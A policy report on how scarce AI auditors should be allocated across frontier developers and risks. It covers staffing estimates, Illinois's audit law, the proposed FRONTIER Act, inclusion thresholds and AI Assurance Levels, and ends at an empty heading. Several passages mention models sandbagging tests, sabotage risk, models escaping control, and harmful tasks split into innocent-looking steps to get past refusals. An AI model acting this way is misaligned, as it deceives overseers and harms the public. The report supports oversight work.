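# Choosing which AI developers and which risks to audit when auditors are scarce

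## What an AI audit is and why auditors are scarce

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI developer (a company that trains AI models or substantially extends what they can do) by an independent party. The auditor uses information the public does not have to check the developer's claims or its compliance with a standard. Older industries have long used similar checks. Accountants go through a firm's books before investors rely on them, and aviation inspectors examine an aircraft before it carries passengers. Developers of the most capable AI models face much lighter scrutiny, partly because few people know how to audit them. Those few cannot look closely at every developer, so somebody has to decide which developers and which risks to audit.

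Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, and that only a small team can copy the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run it. A benchmark provides some evidence by scoring the model's answers to a fixed set of biology questions. Ratings based on public documents, such as the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings, provide some more by grading the company's published safety policy. Neither would catch a company that publishes a good policy and ignores it. To judge whether the two claims hold, an auditor would ask for a version of the model without its safeguards and test what it can do. The auditor would also read the internal test results, including unpublished ones, check that the model under test is the one customers get, and go through the system logs to see who has opened the weights.

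Assurance is the confidence a reader can reasonably place in that verdict. Much of it comes from depth, meaning how much access, time and direct checking went into the audit. An auditor who accepts the company's list of people with access to the weights has done a shallower audit than one who reconstructs the list from the logs, even if both reach the same verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades assurance on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. Coverage is the number of developers, or the share of the total risk, that audits reach.

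An evaluation measures some property of a model, a system or an organisation. An audit is broader and may include several evaluations. Most outside scrutiny of AI developers now consists of evaluations. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot despite its safeguards. The test was serious and OpenAI received the results, but the institute does not learn how the leading models are trained, and a successful attack on one model does not show whether the company guards its weights or follows its own policy. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Among the first audits at the lowest level, they counted a review by the non-profit METR of Anthropic's report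 on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

### Who does the work

Non-profits do much of the auditing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internal workings. The most important government bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

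Developers already hire ordinary security firms for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems with its permission, and for standard certificates of good information security. Brundage and colleagues describe that trade as mature, but the checking of AI-specific weaknesses, such as attacks unique to machine-learning systems, as much less developed. They also list accounting and law firms as potential providers, but don't include them in their account of who examines the most capable models today.

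Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred full-time staff are dedicated to AI auditing, concentrated in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. In late November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leadership and policy team. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 people at the start of the year. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus people in policy, operations and strategy, but The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. The best clue to the American centre's size is Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which gives the British institute more than three times as many staff. If the British institute has 100 staff, the American centre has about 30 or fewer. Together the four bodies have somewhat under 200 people, so "a few hundred" for the whole field looks about right and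 may be slightly high.

The budgets differ more than the headcounts. The British institute gets £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the UK government promised it an additional £120 million in October 2026. The American centre gets $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the ratio closer to one-sixth because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP, an American think tank, judges the money too little for the centre's tasks, even with the loan.

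A headcount also overstates audit capacity, which is better measured in auditor-months, the months of qualified audit work available in a year. METR's staff build software for running evaluations and publish research on how to measure AI agents. The British institute has studied whether chatbots can shift people's political opinions. This work improves later audits but leaves less time for current ones. A specialist in biological weapons also cannot stand in for a penetration tester, so a body with plenty of auditor-months in total may still lack the one person an audit needs.

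### Why money is slow to produce auditors

Paying for more people eases the shortage only slowly, partly because audits require a wide mix of skills. Brundage and colleagues want an audit team to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as chemical or biological weapons. Hardly anyone has all of this expertise, so they expect that for some years a lead auditor will assemble a team from several organisations. Coordinating such a team also takes time, and someone has to take responsibility for the whole audit when each organisation has seen only part of it.

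People who have the technical skills have better-paid options. The New York Times reports that staff at the British institute, apart from its senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A public body can recruit on those terms as long as enough people want to spend time in public service. It probably cannot recruit several times as many people that way, and a moderate raise would not close the pay gap with AI companies.

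Former employees of the developers would be the natural recruits, since they know how these companies work from the inside, but many of them own shares in the company they left. Brundage and colleagues recognize that excluding all shareholders may make the pool too small, while admitting them without safeguards creates an obvious conflict of interest. They propose barring the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. Shareholders cannot always sell at short notice, because several of the developers are private companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange. Selling can also mean giving up a very large gain, which few people will do for a salaried job. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning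 of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion.

Requiring security clearance would further limit who can do the most sensitive audits. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments require it for anyone who examines the internals of highly capable models, since the findings may show how to misuse them. An academic with the right technical skills may be unable or unwilling to get clearance.

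Independence limits auditors' funding as well as the number of people who can do the work. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading companies, who include some of the richest people interested in the subject. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, nevertheless describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and moving some contractors into full-time jobs. The pool of auditors can therefore grow, but only as fast as organisations can hire individual people.

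A larger budget will not by itself solve CAISI's staffing problems. In June 2026 its parent agency, NIST, presented a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the next fiscal year (*Budget Updates and Discussion*, 2026). In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. ABC News reported that the successor resigned after a few months, other staff left, and by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Even if the plan becomes law, the centre will have to persuade scarce specialists to join an office in that condition.

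### How many auditors would be enough

Stein and colleagues made an early estimate of how many staff public bodies would need, and arrived at hundreds for a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. They studied nine auditing regimes in other fields: aviation, medical software, financial accounting, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. They rated how critical the auditing was in each, based on how seriously outsiders could be harmed, how uncertain the risks were, how costly it was to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information was. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the rating was higher, and also where the industry was concentrated in a few firms.

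They estimated how many government audit staff AI would need by dividing the number of such staff in another industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplying by the size of the American generative AI industry, which was $25 billion at the time. Aviation had 1,822 staff and $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 people per billion dollars. At that rate AI would need about 720 people, which they report as a range of 600 to 900. The same calculation gives 100 to 200 people based on medical devices and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. It gives fewer than 30 based on accounting, credit ratings and radio devices, where private auditors do most of the auditing. Advanced AI would therefore need hundreds of government staff or more if it should be audited like aviation or nuclear plants, but only a small supervisory office if it should be audited like radio devices.

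These figures are rough, as the paper acknowledges. The nuclear estimate is based on a count of 36 people and a small revenue figure, so a modest error in either would change the result by hundreds. Revenue is also a doubtful guide to workload. A developer that doubles its sales with the same models does not need twice as much auditing, and this method would assign no auditors to a new company with a dangerous model but no sales. Because the AI industry has grown since 2024, repeating the calculation today would give a larger number, but not a much better estimate of how many auditors are needed.

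Their second estimate starts from the work itself. For each task in the audit of one model or major update, they guessed how many staff would be required within one to three years if the risks turned out to be high. Checking a company's quality management would take one to three people two to eight weeks. Four more demanding kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people a month: attacks by outside experts, tests that use extra tooling to draw out dangerous capabilities and tendencies, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. Together, these four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If "a few hundred" means 300 people working on nothing else, they could run these tests on 90 models a year at the low end of the range and nine at the high end. Adding up the extremes exaggerates the spread, and the estimates date from early 2024, before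 much of the present automation. But at anything near the upper figure, a few developers that each release several models a year would occupy the world's entire audit workforce.

Who should employ these people is disputed. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to carry out the critical tests directly and to leave governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmarks to private firms under supervision. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing because, they argue, governments struggle to hire experts and to keep pace. Many in the second group work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, Brundage's own institute, although the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to each side. The British institute found several of the vulnerabilities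 that OpenAI and Anthropic list in the documents accompanying their recent models, so a government can build a competent testing body, but according to Transformer, the same documents list none found by CAISI.

### The tradeoff, and who makes it

When the number of auditors is fixed, auditing one developer more deeply leaves less time to audit others. An oversight body with 60 auditor-months a year could spend three months on each of twenty developers, or twelve months on each of five. If it planned to audit twenty but extended one audit from three months to twelve, it would use nine more months and could not audit three of the other developers.

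In practice, staff are not interchangeable. If only six of the sixty months belong to biosecurity specialists, and a deep audit needs two of those, the body can complete only three deep audits that include biological risks, however many other staff it has. Auditors can also reuse work done for one developer when they audit the next, which eases the tradeoff. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, with access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies use them. Much of the work of designing such an assessment has to be done only once. METR's staff take the exercise as evidence that, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, periodic assessments of whole companies are more promising than checking each model when it goes on sale.

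The shortage of auditors is most serious for the most thorough audits. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditors could not meet the demand if every leading company asked for the highest level of assurance at once. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is likely achievable, with help from academic researchers and others who already have many of the skills. They offer no staffing calculation to support this, and they have a reason to be optimistic because they want audits to become universal.

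No general rule currently requires auditors to cover every developer, so they choose whom to audit. Brundage and colleagues name two considerations in that choice, which are how much risk auditors expect from a system and how much they will learn from the engagement, for instance by trying a kind of access that no outsider has had before. Giving weight to learning is easy to defend while the methods are new, because a technique developed at one company makes later audits cheaper, but it also draws auditors towards sophisticated and cooperative developers. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that declines access is left out however dangerous its models may be. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent up to January 2026. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its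 release.

Three kinds of decision-maker face this tradeoff, and each controls a different part of it. Legislators decide which developers must be audited and what standard they must meet, usually setting a threshold of computing power, revenue or capability to determine who is covered. A threshold set too low pushes auditors to do shallow work so they can cover every developer above it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes some allowance for the scarcity of auditors by requiring outside evaluation only to the extent that the developer can find a qualified assessor.

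A regulator or government institute faces the allocation decision in its simplest form. It takes the list of developers as given and decides how many months to spend on each, how deeply to examine it, and when to return. Neither the British institute nor CAISI can decide this freely, because they have no regulatory powers of their own and can examine a developer closely only if it agrees. A regulator with a legal right of access could send its best team to the company most reluctant to be audited.

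Private and non-profit auditors decide which engagements to accept and which methods to use, partly with their own survival in mind. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor that specialises in leading AI developers may find it hard to stay under that limit because so few of these developers exist. Auditors also have far less money than the companies they examine, and a developer whose share price falls after a critical report might sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent audit would be most valuable.

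## Listing the developers that could be audited

An oversight body needs to know which companies it could audit before it can choose between five deep audits and twenty light ones. No official register of powerful AI developers exists yet. Outsiders can rarely see the facts that matter most for such a list, like what a company's unreleased models can do. Lawmakers have therefore chosen which developers to list by things that are easier to measure, mainly computing power and money.

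### What each threshold measures and misses

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American legislators have mostly settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10^25. Compute's one advantage over the alternatives is that a developer can estimate it from its hardware and schedule before the model exists, early enough to book an auditor. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and it gets worse with time. Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of skill, and models with last year's dangerous capabilities fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware pushes unremarkable models above it. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can also train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation),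 or have the model do more of its computing while it answers questions, which training thresholds don't count.

Companies that adapt other people's models are hard to classify. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first American state law to require audits of AI developers, counts the computing operations in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task). *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups, objected that small companies building on open-source models would typically fall under this definition. He may be right about the wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from 11 May, covered only developers that themselves used or intended to use that much computing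 power. The final definition is looser, and on one reading it includes a company that lightly adapts a downloaded model. A start-up that did this would still be exempt because its revenue is too low, but a supermarket chain would have to be audited. Legislators surely did not intend that, but they did not make the definition clear enough to rule it out.

The definition also leaves out specialised models. A "foundation model" in the Illinois Act must have broad training data and general output, so a model trained only on genetic sequences falls outside it however much computing it used, even if it could help design a dangerous virus. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, covered such models with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Such a low threshold also catches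 harmless academic models whose makers could not pay for an audit. An oversight body could use it to decide which models get a quick capability test, then audit only the developers whose models show dangerous capabilities.

Revenue mainly measures whether a company can afford an audit. Illinois sets the threshold at $500 million in the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so Meta's advertising sales count and a rich company cannot avoid the rule by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the rule is slow to cover growing companies. A start-up that passes $500 million in February 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and would not have to hire an auditor until 90 days later, about fourteen months after passing the threshold. Inflation and the industry's growth also cause the rule to cover companies it should leave out. Kudon told legislators that "$500 million dollars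 in revenue is actually not that much money" when AI is growing so fast.

The worst omission from a list based on sales is a laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan could train the most capable model in the world and never appear on the list.

The obvious remedy seems to be a threshold on research spending, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, includes one. To count as "large" under the bill, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue over the same period, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales is still left out. Dropping the revenue condition would fix that, but a conglomerate would still have some freedom in deciding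 which salaries and chips to attribute to AI, and an unusually efficient developer may never reach the spending threshold. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company moves closer to being audited when it spends more on safety, though at these sums that probably doesn't change anyone's decisions.

A list based on capability lag would include every developer whose best model is within a set number of months of the state of the art. A leading developer is at most about three months behind, and a follower is between about three months and a year behind. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Illinois legislators that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, by whatever measure he meant, a developer three months behind would have about 60 per cent of the leader's capability, and one a year behind would have an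 eighth.

This list updates itself, unlike one based on compute or revenue thresholds. But someone has to choose the tests, and a model that trails by a year overall may lead in biology. A developer can also look further behind than it is by keeping its best model for internal use. The bigger problem is that a model does not become less dangerous when the leading developers build better ones. Wisor testified that three leading companies had already reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. A developer eighteen months behind them will have a similar model eighteen months later, but a list limited to developers within a year of the leaders will leave that developer out.

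How a company guards its weights, uses unreleased models and has handled past incidents can be good reasons to audit it before another company. But outsiders mostly learn these things from audits, so they can't be used to draw up the first list. A formula can produce that list, and officials can then correct it. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above that line, and a developer above the line can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The FRONTIER Act is much less flexible. Its text lets the responsible official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them, even though the official is supposed to take into account gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

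An oversight body that can write its own rule would do best to list any developer that passes either a compute or a spending threshold, with no revenue condition, and to keep the power to add developers on evidence of dangerous capability. The list will be somewhat too long, but this is less serious than leaving out a dangerous company, which would then get no attention. Removing a harmless company takes an analyst only a few days.

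### The Illinois audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the definitions and thresholds of earlier laws in California and New York, and the yearly independent audit as its most notable addition. From 1 January 2028, the audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million.

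From that date each of these companies must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as the risk that a model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

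The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. A company that promises to test its models for biological risks once a year, and does so, passes on that point even if every specialist thinks it should test monthly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit relatively modest for this reason, and notes that some developers' frameworks contain promises too vague to check, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Companies have some incentive to be vague, because the auditor could find that they broke a precise promise, and the state can fine a company for breaking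 its own framework.

The law firm Cooley reads the duty more broadly and tells clients that AI audits involve verifying that their safeguards work. The statute does not clearly support that reading. An auditor would have to test whether a safeguard works if the framework promises that it does. Otherwise, the auditor would only have to confirm that the company had installed it.

The main dispute in the legislature became who may do the audit. On 13 May John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said he saw nothing "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". He was right, because the version filed two days earlier required only that the audit follow best practices, and set no test of the auditor's competence or independence. Amendments the following week added tests of both and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028. The auditor must now have demonstrated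 competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The report must name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Curran's neighbour probably no longer qualifies as an auditor, but the new rules are still loose. Nobody licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice of one. An accounting firm that has hired a few AI safety specialists on contract could plausibly meet the competence test. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organisation, but an individual auditor who owns shares in the developer apparently only has to disclose them.

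NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, testified that the audit requirement was an "impossible compliance obligation" because neither the companies nor the auditing profession could meet it. State Representative Daniel Didech replied that boutique firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Both overstated their case. There are no certified AI safety auditors, but a firm doesn't need certification to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and firms have until 2028 to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be audited, supported the bill. Didech's confidence would be harder to justify if auditors had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

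The May amendments also let developers withhold more of the audit report from state officials, a drawback that got less attention. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Under the 11 May draft, those officials could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The final text also lets the developer withhold trade secrets and cybersecurity details from them, provided that it describes and justifies each redaction. If an auditor found a serious weakness in how a developer protects its weights, the officials who enforce the Act might therefore learn only that a finding exists.

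Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for companies of this size. Failing to hire an auditor is a violation.

### Requirements and proposals elsewhere

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but NYU Stern reports that it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The three states use the same compute and revenue figures (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so the audits that Illinois requires will in practice cover the companies regulated in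 all three.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. If a developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can also skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. The exception for scarcity does not direct evaluators to where they are most needed. They will go to the developers that search hardest or offer the best terms, and those are unlikely to be the most dangerous ones.

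Federal legislators have proposed more ambitious requirements. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a discussion draft, backed by several members of the House in June 2026, that would require developers to obtain a form of third-party audit. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July with sponsors from both parties, would require a yearly compliance audit of every large developer, much like the Illinois one. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce.

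The verifier's job would be much harder than the Illinois auditor's. It would have to report at least every six months and assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer would have to give the verifier access to its records, staff and systems. The verifier could subcontract some of the work to specialists but would remain responsible for all of it.

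The bill also allows for a shortage of verifiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), written for the bill's sponsors, leaves out. Developers already in the top tier would have to retain a verifier within a year of the government first licensing one "with capacity to accept an engagement". A single verifier with room for one client would start that year for all of these developers, so the clause protects them if there are no verifiers but not if there are too few. The ordinary compliance audit has no such clause and would begin a year after the bill became law, whether or not auditors were available.

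Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because verifiers could update their methods without a new law. Verifiers would first need licences, however. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill makes little provision for the office that would grant them, write the rules for frameworks and verifiers, and review every incident report, all tasks assigned to the under secretary. This objection seems right, and it matters more here than in most bills because the duty to hire a verifier never begins if nobody gets a licence. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit rules on AI developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois Act among its targets. It could therefore displace the modest audit that will happen under that act,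 even though the more demanding assessment meant to replace it might not happen. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

Other proposals rely more on the government itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, recommends binding federal standards for developers' frameworks, with government examiners to check them. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

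The US government already tests some models before release without any of these bills. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement works like a licensing system, because that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned in July. The administration has refused to release details of the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which developers the government considers worth testing, so an oversight body elsewhere cannot use those choices as a starting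 list.

### How many developers qualify today

Illinois will produce the first official count of large frontier developers. These developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly has told the state's emergency management agency to publish a list of those that do. Until then, any count is an estimate, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

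Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI almost certainly qualify. All four took part in METR's risk assessment in May 2026, and all have revenue far above $500 million. xAI very probably qualifies too, since the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 model had passed 10^26 operations. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance have the revenue and train their own large models, but their compute totals are less certain. A reasonable estimate is five to twelve developers worldwide, though Illinois may struggle to enforce its law against those in China. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably contain four to seven American companies. That estimate is consistent with The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, in which Representative Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, says the bill focuses on the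 largest developers.

The number of models will grow much faster than the number of developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. These 90 per cent ranges are based on trends from before the latest growth in AI investment. They also estimate that a moving threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would catch a median of only 14 to 16 models a year.

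### Audits demanded and auditors available

Illinois requires one audit per company rather than one per model, so even twelve covered developers would need only twelve audits a year. Stein and colleagues' estimate for checking a company's quality management is a fair guide to how much work a compliance audit takes. At the upper end of that estimate, each audit would take about six auditor-months, so all twelve would take about 72, or six people working for a year.

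Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field has a few hundred staff, but most of those counted earlier could not take these jobs. Developers cannot hire the British or American government institutes as their yearly auditor, and METR accepts no payment from AI companies. That leaves smaller non-profits such as Apollo Research, along with whatever the security and accounting firms can build by 2028. Finding six full-time people is still feasible. Developers could also reuse one audit for several governments. The memo *AI Audits* proposes a single programme, built around the reports and external evaluations in the EU code, that would also satisfy the audit rules in proposed Illinois and Michigan bills. Auditors would then avoid collecting much of the same evidence twice.

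The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would need far more people for fewer companies. Suppose six very large developers each release two major models a year. Suppose also that a verifier needs the four demanding kinds of test that Stein and colleagues describe before it can call a model's safeguards adequate, and that these tests take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Testing all twelve models would then take 480 to 4,800 person-months a year, or 40 to 400 people working full time. Finding 40 people is difficult but possible if the government licenses several verifiers and they start hiring now. Finding 400 would take everyone in the field, including the government staff whom no developer can hire.

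## Choosing how deep an audit must go

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might need 40 people or 400, depending mostly on how thoroughly they test each model. Before an oversight body pays for more thorough testing, it needs to know what it would learn from the extra months. Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to describe this in their proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels.

### The four assurance levels

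The developer in the earlier example claims that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, and that only a small team can copy the weights. At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They query several versions of the model through an API, which lets software send questions and collect answers. They can read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They run their own unpublished biology questions and spend a limited time trying to break the safeguards. To check the claim about the weights, they get an organisation chart, a few interviews and a written statement from the company.

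An audit like this can catch a model that readily explains how to make a weapon, or a policy that contradicts the company's own documents. It will miss a capability that takes skill to draw out. It will also miss a false statement about who can copy the weights, because at this level the auditors trust most of what the company tells them.

At AAL-2, the auditors work for at least several months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can remove every safeguard, including the model's trained habit of refusing, and look at some of its internal workings. They see samples of the training data and test logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and reports of past incidents. They rerun some of the company's biology tests to check the results, and look for signs that the model did badly on purpose (sandbagging). They compare statistical signatures to confirm that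 customers get the same model the auditors tested. They also ask staff in several departments how decisions are really made, and compare the answers with the written rules. These checks can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that nobody follows, but not a secret training run or a well-organised fraud, since the auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

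AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and may examine any system or decision. Auditors watch large training runs and releases as they happen, and track the company's computing power so that a large undisclosed run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Someone other than the developer has to pay. A company could still deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring itself or by conspiring with others.

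AAL-4 audits use methods from arms control. The auditors assume that a rich and determined developer is trying to cheat, so several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check the chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
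|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty" and without a breakdown. Some of them work for audit organisations, so they know the work well but also have an interest in the price sounding reasonable. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower costs, though auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for tests. The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon after January 2026.

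They recommend AAL-1, the lightest audit, as the minimum for every developer within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2, the next level up, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean, for example, companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. They decline to be more specific because too many other factors affect the choice.

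This is a sensible default, but it sets one level for the whole company, when the depth an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. AAL-1 can largely show whether a model can help with a biological weapon, unless the model is hiding what it can do. Checking whether the company limits access to the weights calls for AAL-2, and checking whether it is secretly training a larger model calls for AAL-3. An oversight body that cares mainly about theft gains little from paying for weeks of extra biology tests.

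### How a correct finding can mislead

An audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

The auditors may have examined the developer's best-behaved system. A developer usually runs many models at once, including staff-only research versions, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers, and some of these have weaker safeguards than the public product. The developer may offer its flagship for audit without meaning to hide the others, because the flagship has the best documentation and the most polished safeguards and is therefore the easiest to hand over.

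A system can also change after the audit while the model stays the same. Suppose auditors test a model in March and find that it cannot carry out a cyberattack. In April the company lets it run code and browse the web, and loosens a filter. The weights are identical, but the March finding is now weak evidence of what the system can do.

Testing the parts of a company's AI system separately can make the company look safer or more dangerous than it is. Parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation, yet complete the same job when a user's software splits it into innocent-looking steps and submits them one at a time. Conversely, a model with alarming skills may pose little risk behind strong controls.

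Finally, a company can protect its public API well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its internal systems exposed, including the servers that store the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with none of those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

Asking the audited model more questions would not prevent any of these errors. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of them. An AAL-2 audit rules out more because the auditors look at more of the company and check that the system they tested is the one in use. Much of a deep audit's value comes from this breadth inside one company. An auditor with two spare months should usually use them to examine a second system, or the servers that hold the weights, before refining the results for the first system.

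### What METR learned inside Anthropic

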